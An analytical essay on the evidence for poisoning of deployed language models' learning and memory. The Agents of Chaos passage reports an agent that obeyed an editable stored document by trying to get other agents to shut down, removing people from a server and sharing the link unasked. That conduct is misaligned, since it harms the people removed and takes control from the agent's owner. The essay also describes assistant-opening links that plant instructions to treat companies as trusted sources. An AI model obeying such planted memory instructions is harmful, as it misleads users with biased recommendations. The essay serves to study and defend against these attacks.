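There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker corrupting what a deployed language model learned from examples, rewards or ratings. Users attacked Tay, but nobody has shown that it learned its abusive language from them. GPT-4o learned flattery partly from users' ratings, but those users weren't attacking it. The clearest recent incidents involve instructions that an assistant stores and later follows.

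Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) provides the best evidence of such attempts in ordinary use. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The links were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

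Seller B could put the same kind of button on its product page, but the assistant would then be following a stored instruction to favour B, not learning from false evidence about deliveries. Microsoft also counted attempts, not successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

The agent-corruption case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how much damage stored instructions can do when they work. A researcher who didn't own the agent, Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and then added invented holidays with special rules for how Ash should behave.

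When reminded to check the document, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link to the document with another agent without being asked. Nobody had given it false examples or rewards. Shapira and colleagues attacked a live system, but it was a laboratory set-up with unusually broad permissions, not a commercial product.

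Corrupted learning would be harder to find than either of these. Microsoft could search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but a false thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one. The attacker may also have stopped by the time the model's behaviour changes.

The change in an agent's behaviour may be too small to notice. Suppose a poisoned agent makes mistakes on 6% of its tasks instead of 5%. A company would need to check about 8,000 tasks from before the change and 8,000 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Even if it detected the difference, it wouldn't know whether the cause was an attack, an ordinary update or a change in what users were asking for.

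To confirm an attack, the company would have to find the false feedback and show that the behaviour goes away without it. That requires old versions of the system and a record of the source of each lesson. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) indicates that such records aren't yet routine. A company that did find an attack might also prefer not to disclose it.

It is also possible that few people have tried. Attackers who want an assistant to recommend their product can use ready-made tools to create the buttons that Microsoft found, which is much easier than working out how a company trains its model and submitting hundreds of false ratings.
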